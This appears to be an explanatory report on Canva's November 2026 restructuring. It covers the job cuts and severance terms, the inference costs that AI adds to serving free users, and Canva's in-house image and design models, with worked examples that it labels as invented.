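# Canva's November 2026 layoffs and its move to in-house generative AI

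## Canva's business and why AI changes its costs

Canva, based in Sydney, Australia, makes online software for designing things such as presentations, posters, social media posts and videos, mostly for people with no design training. Melanie Perkins, Cliff Obrecht and Cameron Adams founded it in 2013. Perkins is chief executive, Obrecht (her husband) is chief operating officer, and Adams is chief product officer. In early 2026 about 265 million people used Canva each month, and its revenue was running at about $4 billion a year.

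On 4 November 2026 Perkins told staff that a restructuring would affect 1,271 people, or 22% of the company. Stan (2026) reported in *‘The hardest moment in our thirteen-year history’* that some will lose their jobs, some will change roles and others will be asked to relocate. At the same time, Canva was building its own AI models, and it had slowed the release of its main AI product because the product cost too much to run. Whether the job cuts and the AI strategy are connected depends in large part on how Canva earns its money and how much each AI request costs it.

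### A free product that sells subscriptions

Before Canva, Perkins and Obrecht ran Fusion Books, an online tool for laying out school yearbooks. Canva took the same idea to a much larger public. According to *Canva*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, its early users were marketers who needed a simple graphic for every new social media post and did not want to pay a designer $30 an hour. Canva let them add text to pictures in a web browser, and had 5 million users within two years. It has since added documents, spreadsheets, websites and video. By September 2026, its users had made 4.5 billion presentations and 1.4 billion documents, according to company figures cited in *Canva's productivity push is starting to gain traction* (Gordon, 2026).

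Most Canva users pay nothing, which is part of the company's strategy. Someone might find Canva by searching the web for "resume templates" or "logo maker", then make a design for free. Some users later subscribe to get more storage, the full picture library or a way to work with colleagues. Sacra lists the Pro plan at $119 a year for one person and the Business plan at $20 per person per month. Larger organisations negotiate their own contracts, and companies with 25 or more users account for about an eighth of revenue.

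At the end of 2025, about 31 million of Canva's 265 million monthly users were paying, or about 12%, so each subscriber in effect subsidizes seven or eight free users. Annual revenue of $4 billion works out to roughly $129 per paying user, close to the price of the Pro plan. Across all users, it is $15 a year each, or about $1.26 a month.

That works if the seven or eight cost almost nothing to serve. A designer makes a flyer template once, and when one more free user opens it, Canva pays only a tiny amount (the marginal cost) to send a copy over the internet and store a small file. Obrecht told colleagues that free users had been very cheap to serve before AI, according to reporting by the technology publication The Information, which *AI应用公司毛利故事遭遇首次"体检"* (董) summarised for Chinese readers. Free users who never pay can still be valuable, since they share designs and bring in colleagues who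 might pay.

Hinchliffe (2026) wrote in *Canva's AI reckoning is forcing Melanie Perkins to rethink the company* that Canva turned a profit five years in, and Sacra describes it as profitable for seven years running. These claims need qualifying because Canva pays its staff partly in shares. It recorded a loss of $222 million in its 2022 accounts, which Startup Daily, an Australian business news site, traced largely to $482 million in employee benefits. Without the shares it handed out, it would have made a profit of $260 million that year. Share payments use no cash, so Canva could truthfully say that it lived off its own income, but they are still a cost to the existing owners.

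### Growth before 2026

How fast Canva grew depends on the measure of revenue. The company mostly quotes *annualized* revenue, also called annual recurring revenue, which is the yearly value of the subscriptions in force at one moment. A customer who signs up for $10 a month counts as $120 from the first day. *Recognized* revenue, the measure used in accounting, is what a company earned over a completed period. In a growing business, annualized revenue is higher than recognized revenue.

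Obrecht told a Sydney conference in 2025 that Canva's annualized revenue had reached $3.3 billion, up 50% from the $2.2 billion the company reported in May 2024, according to Capital Brief's *Canva revenue climbs 50% in just over a year amid enterprise growth*. Conrad puts the figure at $3.5 billion in October 2025 and $4 billion at the end of the year in *‘We’re Still Only 1 Percent of the Way There’*, an interview with Adams.

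Published growth rates for 2025 differ. Asplund (2026), in *Canva at $4B ARR growing 43% YoY*, estimated 43%, starting from $2.8 billion at the end of 2024. SaaStr, a publication for people who run software companies, gave 35% and attributed it to Obrecht. Both put annualized revenue at $4 billion, so if the 35% is also a year-on-year change in that measure, they differ on the starting figure, which would be about $2.96 billion at 35% growth. That figure is uncertain anyway, since Asplund's firm, Sacra, writing in December 2024, had put Canva at $2.55 billion.

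Sources also disagree on Canva's 2025 revenue. *Canva debuts a new suite of agentic tools* (Gordon, 2026) reported the $4 billion as revenue for the year, though it is an annualized figure. Sacra cites $3.5 billion from Canva's own review of 2025 and attributes the gap to the difference between annualized and recognized revenue. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Canva's revenue for the second quarter of 2026, which was $921.9 million, up 25.2% on a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *Canva’s backers cut $7.1bn from its valuation* (2026). The same quarter of 2025 must then have brought in about $736 million. For 2025 to reach $3.5 billion, the other three quarters would have had to average $921 million, as much as Canva was earning a year later. The $3.5 billion seems more likely to be October's annualized figure, and recognized revenue for 2025 was probably nearer $3 billion.

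In April 2026, at its customer conference in Los Angeles, Canva claimed more than $4 billion in annualized revenue, the trade publication Mediaweek reported. Its second-quarter revenue multiplied by four is lower, at about $3.7 billion.

Outsiders have had little to check any of this against, because Canva is privately held and its main Australian companies lodged their 2024 accounts almost eleven months late, on 27 March 2026. The Australian corporate regulator, ASIC, issued infringement notices totalling A$792,000 over the delay. The companies paid, which under Australian rules is not an admission of guilt. ASIC's *Canva Group pays $792,000 in infringement notices* (2026) also confirms that the Australian group lodged its 2025 reports on 30 April 2026. Until then, people writing about Canva's recent growth relied mostly on what its founders said on stage and in interviews.

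Still, Canva grew by a third or more in 2025 under every version of the figures, so its growth did slow in 2026. It was down to 25% by the middle of the year, and in August Canva forecast 20% for the full year.

### What an AI request costs

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, video or designs from a written request. For example, a café owner can type "one-page autumn menu, warm colours, prices on the right" and get a menu. In older versions of Canva, the owner would have picked a template and filled it in.

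The program that does this is a *model*, and a company pays first to train it and then to run it. During training, computers process a vast number of examples, such as finished menus and posters with descriptions attached, and adjust the model's internal numbers until its output resembles them. The company pays for this before any café owner uses the model, and the amount is the same whether ten people use it or ten million. Inference is the use of the trained model, and inference cost is what the company pays for computing each time the model answers a request. Generating the autumn menu has an inference cost, and so does generating a second version with the prices on the left.

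Derek Hernandez, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, compared training to building a pickup truck and inference to fueling and repairing it. *Canva was the rare startup that grew fast and made money* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes his conclusion that "AI is making SaaS no longer a zero marginal cost solution". SaaS, or software as a service, is software that customers use over the internet and usually pay for by subscription, and Canva is a typical example.

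Where the model comes from affects the price. A third-party model is made by another company, and Canva pays to use it. Canva's first AI writing tool, Magic Write, ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, and its video generator used a model from the company Runway. Canva trains and runs in-house models itself. The main example is the Canva Design Model, announced in October 2025, which produces designs in layers that the user can edit. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models, and companies like Canva usually rent it from a leading AI laboratory. If the café owner uploads forty pages of sales figures and asks for a pitch to investors, a frontier model may be worth its price. A small specialised model can cut the background out of a photograph of a croissant, because that job is much narrower.

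An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, calling other tools as it goes. Gordon's example, from the April 2026 launch of the agent-based Canva AI 2.0, is a request for Canva to search the web overnight for technology news, work out what is trending, design social media posts about it and schedule them. For this one request, the model may run many times to plan the search, read the results, write the text, lay out the post and check it. Each run adds to the inference cost, and later runs often have to reread what earlier ones produced.

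### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a design service has 1,000 users, of whom 120 pay $10 a month and 880 pay nothing. Hosting costs 5 cents per user per month. The company then adds an AI feature that costs it 4 cents per request. Each free user makes 10 requests a month, and each subscriber makes 30. These numbers are invented, except for the 12% share of paying users, which is roughly Canva's.

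| Invented monthly figures | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from 120 subscribers | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Hosting for 1,000 users | $50 | $50 |
| AI requests from 880 free users | $0 | $352 |
| AI requests from 120 subscribers | $0 | $144 |
| Left for staff and everything else | $1,150 | $654 |

The money left over has fallen by 43%, even though no users have left or complained and the feature may be very popular. Most of the new cost comes from people who pay nothing. If the feature becomes an agent that runs the model five times per request, the AI bill rises from $496 to $2,480, about twice the revenue.

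Growth also gets more expensive. Before AI, another 1,000 free users would have cost this company $50 a month, and five upgrades would have covered it. With the AI feature, they would cost $450. A free user who upgrades now brings in $10 but also makes more requests, so the company gains $9.20 per upgrade and needs 49 upgrades to break even. The example doesn't account for the possibility that a good AI feature might persuade that many users to subscribe, but the company has to pay for the requests before it knows whether they will.

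Subscribers are no longer reliably profitable either. A flat fee suits a product that costs about the same to provide to each customer, but when every AI request costs money, the heaviest users can cost more to serve than their subscriptions bring in.

None of these accounts gives Canva's actual inference cost per request. Sacra reports that people were using Canva's AI tools 800 million times a month around the end of 2025, up 700% in a year, so each cent of average cost per use would add up to $96 million a year. Canva could easily absorb that on revenue of $4 billion, but an average of ten cents would take almost a quarter of its revenue. Canva earns $1.26 a month per user, counting those who don't pay, and one request a day from every user at the hypothetical price of 4 cents would use up nearly all of it.

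In April 2026, Canva planned to ration its free AI service, charge heavy users more, and make each request cheaper. Free users would get its basic AI and a small number of credits for premium models, Gordon reported, while paid tiers would rise to $100 a month, a level Obrecht called "almost all-you-can-eat". Obrecht said that with 265 million people using the service, "we have to own our models".

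The reason for that last remark is volume. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an in-house model costs $10 million to train and saves 3 cents on every request that would otherwise go to a third-party model. It would pay for itself after 333 million requests. A small design company might never reach that number, but Canva would reach it in a little over four months if a tenth of its 800 million monthly AI uses suited the model. This calculation holds only if the in-house model is good enough for users to accept and is ready when the demand comes.

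### Timeline

The dates below follow Asplund, Sacra, Gordon, The Next Web and Stan.

- **July 2024:** Canva buys Leonardo.Ai, an Australian company that makes image-generating models.
- **August 2025:** An employee share sale values Canva at $42 billion.
- **October 2025:** Canva announces the Canva Design Model.
- **December 2025:** Annualized revenue reaches about $4 billion, with 265 million monthly users.
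- **16 April 2026:** Canva announces Canva AI 2.0.
- **3 August 2026:** The *Australian Financial Review* reports that Canva has cut its 2026 growth forecast from 30% to 20%.
- **14 August 2026:** The same newspaper reports that two of Canva's long-standing investors, Blackbird and Airtree, have lowered their valuation of it to $34.9 billion.
- **4 November 2026:** Perkins announces the restructuring, which affects 1,271 people.

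## The restructuring announced in November 2026

Melanie Perkins announced the restructuring in a note to staff, which Canva also posted on its website. Reports date the note to either 3 or 4 November because it was Wednesday in Sydney and still Tuesday in the United States. Perkins wrote that Canva's growth had slowed for the first time in a decade and that new technology was changing what people expect from its products. According to *Canva cuts jobs in major restructure affecting 1,200 staff* (2026), in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, she decided "after months of thinking" and concluded that "small changes won't be enough". She wanted to "refound" Canva around small teams that make their own decisions.

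### How many people lose their jobs

Canva has not disclosed how many of the 1,271 affected staff are losing their jobs. The total also includes people who are changing roles and people whom Canva is asking to move to what Perkins called centralised hubs. The company would not confirm the number of job losses to Information Age. Perkins didn't give one in her note either, according to *Canva announces layoffs, job changes for about 22% of workforce* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by The Straits Times.

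If the 1,271 affected staff are 22% of the company, Canva employs about 5,800 people. Because the percentage is rounded, the total could be anywhere from about 5,650 to 5,910. Capital Brief had earlier put the workforce at about 5,000, which would make the affected staff about a quarter of the company. Canva may have hired since then, or the 5,000 may have been a rough figure. The 22% is the better guide because it comes from Canva.

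The 1,271 figure includes employees who are changing roles or were asked to relocate, as well as those laid off. Fortune's summary of Hinchliffe's article mentions "layoffs of 22% of its workforce", but Hinchliffe wrote that Canva had laid off or asked to relocate that share. Her wording also omits the people changing roles. The number of people who leave could be much smaller than 1,271. As hypothetical examples, Canva would shrink by about 16% if 900 of the 1,271 left, and by about 5% if 300 left. Both are compatible with what Canva has announced.

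Canva may not have known the final number when it announced the restructuring. Perkins wrote of people "being asked to consider" relocating, so some of them could decline. The press coverage doesn't cover what happens to those who do, including whether they can keep a job or leave on the same terms as everyone else. The timing also varies by country. Stan reported that Canva would follow local rules in its talks with affected staff, and some countries require employers to consult staff before making a redundancy final.

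Canva sent affected staff a calendar invitation to an optional one-on-one meeting with a senior leader in their area. Those leaving kept their work email and Slack accounts only until the end of that week. Perkins also promised an all-staff meeting to answer questions. Information Age, quoting her note, dates it 10 November, while *Canva to lay off workers, require return to offices* (Keys, 2026) gives 11 November. Time zones don't explain the difference, because Sydney is ahead of the United States and the American report has the later date. The 10th is more likely to be right. News outlets do not appear to have reported what Perkins said at the meeting, or any later count of job losses.

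### One product organisation

Canva is merging its Product, Growth and Platform divisions into a single Product Org. At software companies, product teams generally build the features that customers use, growth teams try to get more people to sign up and pay, and platform teams maintain shared systems such as logins, storage and payments. Canva may have divided the work somewhat differently.

Suppose a company organised this way wants to let free users try a paid feature for one day. The product team owns the feature, the growth team owns the screen that invites people to subscribe, and the platform team owns the code that checks who has paid. Each team has its own manager and priorities, so a fairly small change has to wait for all three. If the three teams merged, the combined team could be responsible for the whole trial. Perkins wrote that Canva had tried "many ways" to reduce complexity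 in recent years, and that she wanted staff to spend "less time navigating how work gets done".

Merging the three divisions does not guarantee this, because they can report to the same person and still need each other's approval. The outcome depends largely on how Canva structures the teams inside the new organisation. The published accounts contain little detail on that beyond the general aim of giving each team more responsibility.

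### Broader roles and fewer managers

Perkins also wrote of "reducing subspecialisation", which means merging narrow specialist jobs into broader ones. For example, a company with one designer for welcome emails and another for pricing pages might decide that one person should do both. One designer's role would change, and the other may have no job left. A single decision can therefore put people into two of the three groups, which is one reason it is hard to estimate job losses from a description of the new structure.

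The Information's *Canva Lays Off Workers After AI Rollout Problems* quotes Perkins as writing that Canva was "consolidating overlapping responsibilities" and also ensuring that teams had "the right mix of skills and experience". The second aim suggests that some people were affected because of their skills, even if nobody else was doing the same work. In the passages that reporters quoted, she did not say which skills Canva wanted more or less of.

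The third structural change is to remove layers of management. How many management jobs this eliminates depends on how many people report to each manager. A company of 5,800 has about 970 managers if each has six direct reports, and about 580 if each has ten. These ratios are invented, as Canva hasn't published its own, but they show that a company can lose hundreds of management positions without changing what it makes. Some of the managers might go back to design or engineering and count as role changes, while others would leave.

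### Sydney and the return to the office

Canva will base more of its product teams and specialists in Sydney and ask some staff to move there. It has staff in 37 countries, and Perkins wrote that this had "brought enormous benefits and talent" but had also made it harder to gather the right people to solve complex problems. She referred to "centralised hubs" in the plural, so other staff may be asked to move elsewhere, but the reports don't name any other hubs.

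For some people this could mean moving to another country. Perkins acknowledged that relocating was "a big decision" and promised "comprehensive support", but the coverage doesn't specify what Canva will pay for or how long people have to decide.

From January 2027, Canva will also expect most of its hybrid staff to work from their local office two to three days a week. Keys adds that the exact arrangement depends on local requirements. The figure of 1,271 includes only job losses, role changes and relocations, so it excludes staff who keep the same job but have to come in under this rule.

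### Which teams and products are affected

*Canva exit package praised as tech company announces layoffs* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Canva has not published a breakdown of the layoffs by job title, department or country. Under the new structure, the jobs of managers and of specialists in the three merging divisions look particularly exposed, but there is no public list of the roles Canva has cut. Canva is not reported to have closed any products as part of the restructuring.

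Canva's AI research division, Canva Original Research and Exploration (CORE), was releasing products right up to the restructuring, as the company expanded its own AI models. Hale (2026), in *Canva launches Craft*, reported on a new in-house image model on 23 October, and Greenwood wrote that Canva announced another model, Brush, the week before the job cuts. These releases don't show whether any CORE staff were among the 1,271, and there are no reports either way.

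More has been reported about Leonardo.Ai, the image-generation company that Canva bought in 2024, but the reports predate the November announcement. The Australian, a national newspaper, reported that Canva had sidelined Leonardo's AI video unit without announcing it, and that staff feared many of them, perhaps most, would lose their jobs in a shake-out. The newspaper cited sources inside Leonardo's North Sydney headquarters. Canva denied planning job cuts there and said it was speeding up an integration it had already planned, according to Capital Brief's *Canva rules out job cuts as part of Leonardo AI integration*.

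Canva had given a similar assurance about the whole company. Cliff Obrecht had shared an internal message about how quickly the AI company Anthropic was releasing products, with a screenshot putting Anthropic's staff at roughly half the size of Canva's. Employees took it as a hint about job cuts, and he deleted it within hours. A spokesperson then said there were no plans for layoffs, Capital Brief reported. That may well have been true at the time, since Perkins could have decided on the restructuring later. But because layoffs followed that assurance, Canva's earlier denial about Leonardo is only weak evidence that Leonardo's staff were spared in November. The fears reported by The Australian are not evidence that they were cut.

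Less is known about Canva's other businesses:

- Affinity is a family of professional design programs that compete with Adobe's Photoshop. Keys lists its maker, Serif, among the companies that Canva has acquired, but doesn't mention any changes there.
- The marketing tools include Canva Grow 2.0, with which businesses make advertisements and learn from how they perform. In an announcement that appears in Releasebot's *Canva Release Notes*, Canva described Grow 2.0 as "the beginning of something bigger". The similar name should not be taken to mean that Canva Grow is the Growth division that Perkins is merging.
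- Simtheory and Ortto are two companies that Canva acquired in 2026. Keys includes them in a list of AI-related acquisitions and doesn't say what will happen to them.

No cuts, closures or transfers at these businesses have been reported in connection with the restructuring. Perkins said Canva would keep investing in its products and global operations, but this was a general statement, not a promise about any particular team.

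The layoffs are Canva's first on this scale. The Information called them the first job cuts since the company's founding in 2013, but Canva had already laid off most of its technical writers in 2025.

### What departing staff receive

Everyone who leaves Canva gets at least six months' salary, wherever they live, including any redundancy pay they are owed by law. For example, someone who earns $150,000 a year and is legally entitled to eight weeks' pay, or about $23,000, would get at least $75,000 in total, including the $23,000.

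The payments also delay any savings. An employee who leaves in November with six months' pay costs Canva about as much in wages as one who stays until May. If the average salary were $150,000, another invented figure, every 100 departures would cost at least $7.5 million up front and then save $15 million a year. Canva would therefore save little on wages before the middle of 2027.

Departing staff keep their healthcare for 12 months in places where Canva provides it, according to Human Resources Director's *Canva job cuts affect 1,271 roles in first redundancy round* (2026), which cites The Sydney Morning Herald. This matters most in countries such as the United States, where many people get health insurance through their employer. Departing staff also get a year of Canva's counselling and support service, which covers their families, and can keep their MacBooks.

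Canva is removing the one-year "cliff" on share grants for recent hires who lose their jobs. Technology companies often grant shares that an employee earns gradually, or *vests*, over several years, but anyone who leaves before the cliff, at the end of the first year, gets nothing. Without the cliff, a new employee due to receive 4,800 shares over four years, or 100 a month, who loses their job after ten months would keep 1,000 shares instead of none, assuming that Canva counts month by month.

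The value of those shares is harder to estimate. Canva is not listed on a stock exchange, so staff have relied on the company to arrange share sales, like the one in August 2025. Two of its main investors have since lowered their valuations of the company.

The more unusual part of the package is the Canva Collective Fund, through which departing employees can apply for a $10,000 grant to start a business or run a project that benefits their local community. Canva takes no ownership in return. If all 1,271 affected staff left and received a grant, the fund would cost $12.7 million, about a third of one per cent of a year's revenue. The actual cost will be lower because some of them are staying and the grants are not automatic.

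Canva is also offering career coaching, interview practice and a year of LinkedIn Premium. Some of its recruiters will review departing employees' résumés. These employees can also join a directory that Canva will share with investors, partners and others in the industry.

### Reactions to the announcement

Much of the early reaction concerned the severance terms. Mark Di Stefano, an editor at the *Australian Financial Review*, called them "exceedingly generous", and Jasveer Singh, the founder of a dating company, praised the announcement as "a master-class in how to handle layoffs". Hinchliffe reported similar praise on LinkedIn for Perkins's candour. Hinchliffe, who had profiled Perkins in 2022 and kept up with her since, thought the emotion in the note was real.

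Greenwood also quotes a social media user who suspected that the grants came with fine print and that Canva would want something back if a business succeeded. Canva's statement that it takes no ownership partly addresses this suspicion. The same user argued that the package gave people no real security, a fair concern for anyone who needs more than six months to find work. Neither Hinchliffe nor Greenwood quotes anyone who was leaving Canva, so the praise comes from people who did not have to live on the package.

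## The generative models Canva builds itself

Canva gained much of its ability to build AI models by buying Leonardo.Ai, a Sydney company with an image generator and its own text-to-image model, Phoenix. Sacra's *Canva Becomes AI Stack Owner* dates the deal to 29 July 2024 and puts the price at $370 million. Sacra describes Canva before the purchase as a reseller of other companies' AI features. Owning Phoenix let Canva train the model further, adapt it to its editor and work on reducing the cost of each image.

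### From Leonardo.Ai to CORE

The purchase also brought in researchers. Capital Brief's *‘Biggest transformation yet’* reports that Leonardo seeded Canva's research division, CORE, which had more than 120 people by April 2026. Constellation Research's *Canva revamps its platform with Canva AI 2.0* and SiliconANGLE (2026) both report more than 100 researchers, which is consistent with the CORE figure if some of its staff do other work. Either figure is about 2% of Canva's 5,800 employees.

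Canva said in April that its first generation of models had taken over two years to develop, and that it could now train, evaluate and release a new one in as little as a month. It had owned Leonardo for less than 21 months by then, so some of the work must have started before the purchase, either at Leonardo or among Canva's own engineers. The one-month figure may refer to improving an existing model, which takes far less computing than training one from scratch, but this is unclear from Canva's wording.

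In October 2025 Canva announced the Canva Design Model, which it had built from scratch. The Letter Two's *Canva’s New Design Model and AI Assistant* calls it medium-sized, and Danny Wu, Canva's head of AI products, said it was smaller than the leading language models. A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A smaller model usually needs less computing for each answer. Canva didn't disclose the number of parameters or share any benchmark results that outsiders could compare with those of other models. Wu said Canva wanted a model that understood how a design fits together, rather than the best model for every task, "from coding to general conversation chatter".

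Canva trained the model on its own design elements, according to Design Compass' *Canva's new AI model and creative OS*. Canva's files record which parts of a design are text, which are photographs and how large each one is, unlike the pictures of finished posters that an outside laboratory can collect from the web. Some of this material comes from designers who sell their work on Canva. The Letter Two reports that in 2023 Canva set up a $200 million fund that pays royalties to designers who consent to AI training on their work.

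### How to change one word on a poster

Suppose the café owner from the earlier example asks for a jazz night poster. The poster has "Saturday" on it, but the concert is on Sunday. How hard the error is to fix depends on the kind of file the model produced.

Many image generators are *diffusion models*. During training, a program adds random noise to pictures until they look like television static, and the model learns to estimate the noise so that the program can remove it. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure static and removes a little at a time, using the written request to guide each step. These generators typically compose the whole image at once, even though they refine it gradually, according to *Planning Generated Images In Stages*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

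The result is a flat image, a grid of coloured pixels. An image of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels has about 4.2 million of them. Some form the word "Saturday", but the file doesn't record which ones, or that they form a word.

The café owner therefore can't click on the word and retype it. She can ask for a new poster that says "Sunday", but the saxophonist, colours and lettering may all change. She could also ask an editing model to repaint only the area around the word. That preserves more of the poster, but the model still has to imitate the lettering and fill in the background that the longer word covered. Design Compass quotes Canva's global head of product as saying that newer models can edit flat images precisely from a written request, but that it remained hard to reach a finished design through requests alone.

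The Canva Design Model produces a set of separate objects, or layers. For this poster, they might look like this:

| Layer (invented example) | What the file records |
|---|---|
| Background | A picture of a saxophonist that fills the page |
| Headline | The text "Jazz night", with its font, size, colour and position |
| Date | The text "Saturday, 8 pm", with its font, size, colour and position |
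| Logo | The café's logo, bottom right |

To correct this poster, the owner clicks on the date and types "Sunday". The editor redraws that text box in the same font and leaves the other layers alone. In Canva AI 2.0, users can also ask for such changes in conversation. Canva promised in its April 2026 announcement, which appears in Agile Brand Guide's *Canva Unveils Canva AI 2.0, Reimagining How The World Designs and Works*, "Ask Canva AI to change something, and only that changes."

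Layers also affect what Canva pays. When the owner retypes the word herself, no AI model runs, so the correction has no inference cost. With a flat image, each attempt at a correction requires another request. Constellation Research suggested that the feature would be worthwhile if it saved a user ten prompts. At a hypothetical price of 3 cents per request, ten prompts cost 30 cents, almost a quarter of the $1.26 that Canva earns per user each month.

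The two kinds of model can work together. The saxophonist in the background layer is still a flat picture, and Canva has used Lucid Origin, an image model it gained through Leonardo, to generate images and design elements. Text within such a picture, such as a neon sign behind the musician, would still be hard to change.

Canva offers Magic Layers for existing flat images. EMARKETER's *Canva’s Magic Layers reframes the AI creative workflow* reports that it uses the Design Model to separate a picture into editable text boxes, objects and a background. This is harder than starting with layers, because the model has to work out which pixels belong together and what was behind them.

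### The speed and cost claims of April 2026

When Canva announced Canva AI 2.0 in April, it also published figures for three in-house models. Proteus does style transfer, redrawing one picture in the look of another, such as turning a photograph of the café into a watercolour. Lucid Origin makes images from text, and I2V turns a still image into a short video. The last column of the table applies Canva's figures to a hypothetical job that would take another model 60 seconds and cost $1.

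| Model | Claimed speed | Claimed cost | The invented job would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteus | 2 times faster | 23 times cheaper | 30 seconds and 4.3 cents |
| Lucid Origin | 5 times faster | 30 times cheaper | 12 seconds and 3.3 cents |
| I2V | 7 times faster | 17 times cheaper | 8.6 seconds and 5.9 cents |

Canva summarised these as "up to 7x faster and 30x cheaper than comparable frontier alternatives", according to TechIntelPro's *Canva Unveils Canva AI 2.0, Reimagining How the World Designs and Works*. The summary combines I2V's speed with Lucid Origin's cost, and none of the three models achieves both. Gordon omitted "up to" and reported that Canva claimed both figures for its AI services in general.

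The reports don't name the "comparable frontier alternatives", which could be the most expensive image and video models on the market or models closer to the average price. It is also unclear whether Canva included the same kinds of costs on both sides of the comparison. If it compared its own computing bill with a supplier's list price, part of the difference would be the supplier's profit and research budget, while Canva's own research spending would be left out.

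The measurements are Canva's own. Capital Brief names Canva's press release and media briefing as its sources and discloses that its reporter travelled to the launch as Canva's guest. None of the coverage includes an independent test. Outsiders with access to the models could time them and judge the pictures, but only Canva knows what it spends on each picture.

The published comparison also leaves out quality. If a user needs three attempts to get a usable picture from Lucid Origin but only one from the rival model, its cost advantage falls from 30 times to 10, and its speed advantage from 5 times to less than 2. Canva may have good evidence that its pictures are just as usable, but the April figures don't include it.

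Canva's figures also don't cover the Canva Design Model or the language models that an agent needs to read a request, search the web and plan the work. The figures could be accurate for pictures and video even if Canva's total AI bill was still rising.

### Craft and the releases of late 2026

Canva released its next image model, Craft, on 22 October 2026, less than two weeks before it announced the restructuring. Hale called Craft Canva's first publicly available image model, although Canva had listed Lucid Origin among its own models in April. Hale probably didn't count Lucid Origin because it came through Leonardo, whereas Canva designed and trained Craft from scratch. *캔바, 디자인용 자체 이미지 모델 ‘크래프트’…구도·글자를 먼저 설계한 뒤 그린다* (송, 2026), an article on the Korean news site Wikitree, reports that Leonardo's researchers helped with that work. Canva was therefore still using Leonardo's research staff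 to develop new models, whatever happened to its video unit.

Craft makes an image in two stages. A planning model sets what goes into the picture, how large each thing is, what should stand out and where the text goes. A second model then draws the image from that plan. For the jazz poster, the planning model would reserve a clear area for the date before the second model drew the saxophonist, so the text would be less likely to cover his face. Craft can write text in 55 languages and produce images in more than 30 shapes.

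Craft still produces a flat image, which the user can convert with Magic Layers. According to EconoTimes' *Canva Launches Craft Image Model That Plans Layouts Before Rendering* (2026), Canva says the planning stage also makes it easier to change one element without disturbing the rest, and the company plans more advanced editing features.

Canva trained Craft on millions of human-made templates, including menus, presentations and infographics. It then refined the model with selected examples and *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Professional designers gave feedback along the way.

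There is more evidence about quality for Craft than for the models in the April announcement. Designers and researchers working with Canva judged over 25,000 pairs of images, each with one from Craft and one from a leading competitor. Canva does not say how often Craft won. It also cites DesignArena, a website that ranks models by public vote, where Craft entered in fourth place among image models. Craft ranked first of 87 models for people and portraits, first of 85 for landscapes and nature, second for abstract patterns and fourth for products.

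Canva also reported that its model's fourth place made it the second-ranked image laboratory on DesignArena. Both rankings can be true if DesignArena ranks laboratories by their best model and the top three models all come from one company. The rankings, which both come from Canva's announcement, show that its pictures can compete with those of much larger companies. They are less informative about posters and menus, because Craft's two first places are for portraits and landscapes, while Canva designed it above all for images that combine objects with readable text.

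EconoTimes reports that Canva linked the Craft project to the computing demands of running AI for so many people, and that it is developing two faster versions to reduce the cost of each image. They are called Craft-fast and Craft-ultrafast, according to *Canva、自社初の画像生成AIモデル「Craft」公開 構図を先に計画し2K出力* (久遠, 2026). Canva is using *distillation* (training a faster model to imitate a slower one) and its own software for running the models. It has not announced release dates, and the coverage gives no figure for Craft's cost.

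Canva has published a cost claim for Lucid Origin and a quality ranking for Craft, but it hasn't published both for either model. Outsiders would need both figures for the same model to judge whether in-house models are a good replacement for rented ones.

Outside developers can pay to use Craft through a public API, a connection that lets one program call another. If many of them do, Canva can spread the cost of its research over more requests. Canva also plans a connection that will let AI assistants call Craft directly. Brush, the model Canva announced the week before the job cuts, has had much less coverage than Craft.

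### Renting first and building later

Stef Corazza, Canva's head of AI research, has set out a strategy in which the company starts with a good third-party model, learns from how people use it, and then replaces it with an in-house model. Canva has not tried to replace every outside model.

This order is practical because it is hard to know which model to build before people use the feature. Suppose Canva adds a photo-editing tool that runs on a rented frontier model at 3 cents per request. After a million requests, it finds that 700,000 were only to remove a background. Canva could train a small in-house model to do that and keep sending the more unusual requests to the frontier model.

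The saving is smaller than those proportions suggest. In this invented example, the tool originally cost $30,000 per million requests. If the in-house model costs one-thirtieth as much per request, its 700,000 requests would cost $700, while the other 300,000 would still cost $9,000. Canva would cut its bill by about two-thirds, but the rented model would account for 93% of what remains. Making the in-house model even cheaper would save at most another $700. To save much more, Canva would have to move more of the difficult requests to its own model or pay less for them.

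Under this strategy, Canva also pays the most per request at the start, while it is still learning what people want. If a feature becomes popular quickly, Canva can face a large bill before the replacement is ready.

Several outside suppliers appear in accounts of Canva's products, though Canva doesn't seem to have published a current list:

- **OpenAI:** Sacra names it as one of the companies behind the text, image and video features in Canva, alongside Leonardo's Phoenix.
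- **Runway:** Sacra lists the video company in the same group.
- **Google:** its Veo 3 model makes video clips with sound from written requests, according to Sacra's *Platforms vs Specialists in AI Video*.

Canva can use its own video model, I2V, alongside Google's Veo 3, which it rents. I2V starts from an image the user already has, while Veo 3 can start from a sentence and add sound. Canva could move many simple animations to I2V and still need Google for the rest.

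In April, Anthropic deepened a partnership with Canva that lets people make and edit Canva designs inside Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude. The partnership gives Canva another way to reach users, but it doesn't show that Canva pays Anthropic for a model.

### Does a company with so many free users need its own models?

Cliff Obrecht's first argument for in-house models is the cost of serving free users. He told Gordon that a company can use investors' money to cover that cost for only so long, so Canva had to own both its models and the infrastructure that runs them. In Infinity Compliance's *Canva’s Cameron Adams*, he said Canva's models cost between a fifth and a thirtieth as much as frontier models, and that this allowed Canva to offer much of its AI to free users. The smallest cost advantage in the April figures was 17 times, so his range must include other models or use a different way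 of measuring.

송, citing Startup Daily, describes a fraud in which people exploited the link between Canva and Leonardo to collect free AI credits and resell them. Cheaper models reduce the loss from each credit stolen this way.

A hypothetical calculation shows why the number of users matters so much. Suppose each of Canva's 265 million monthly users makes 10 images a month, and a rented model costs 3 cents per image. The user count is real, but the usage and price are assumptions. The monthly bill would be $79.5 million, or $2.65 million at one-thirtieth of the price. Over a year, the difference would be $922 million, or 23% of Canva's annualized revenue.

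That example implies 2.65 billion images a month, more than three times the 800 million monthly uses of all Canva's AI tools combined. If all 800 million uses were images, the rented model would cost $24 million a month and the in-house model $800,000, which would still save $278 million a year.

Canva would save most of the $79.5 million even if its model were only five times cheaper, not 30. The bill would fall to $15.9 million, a saving of 80%. At 30 times cheaper, the saving would be about 97%.

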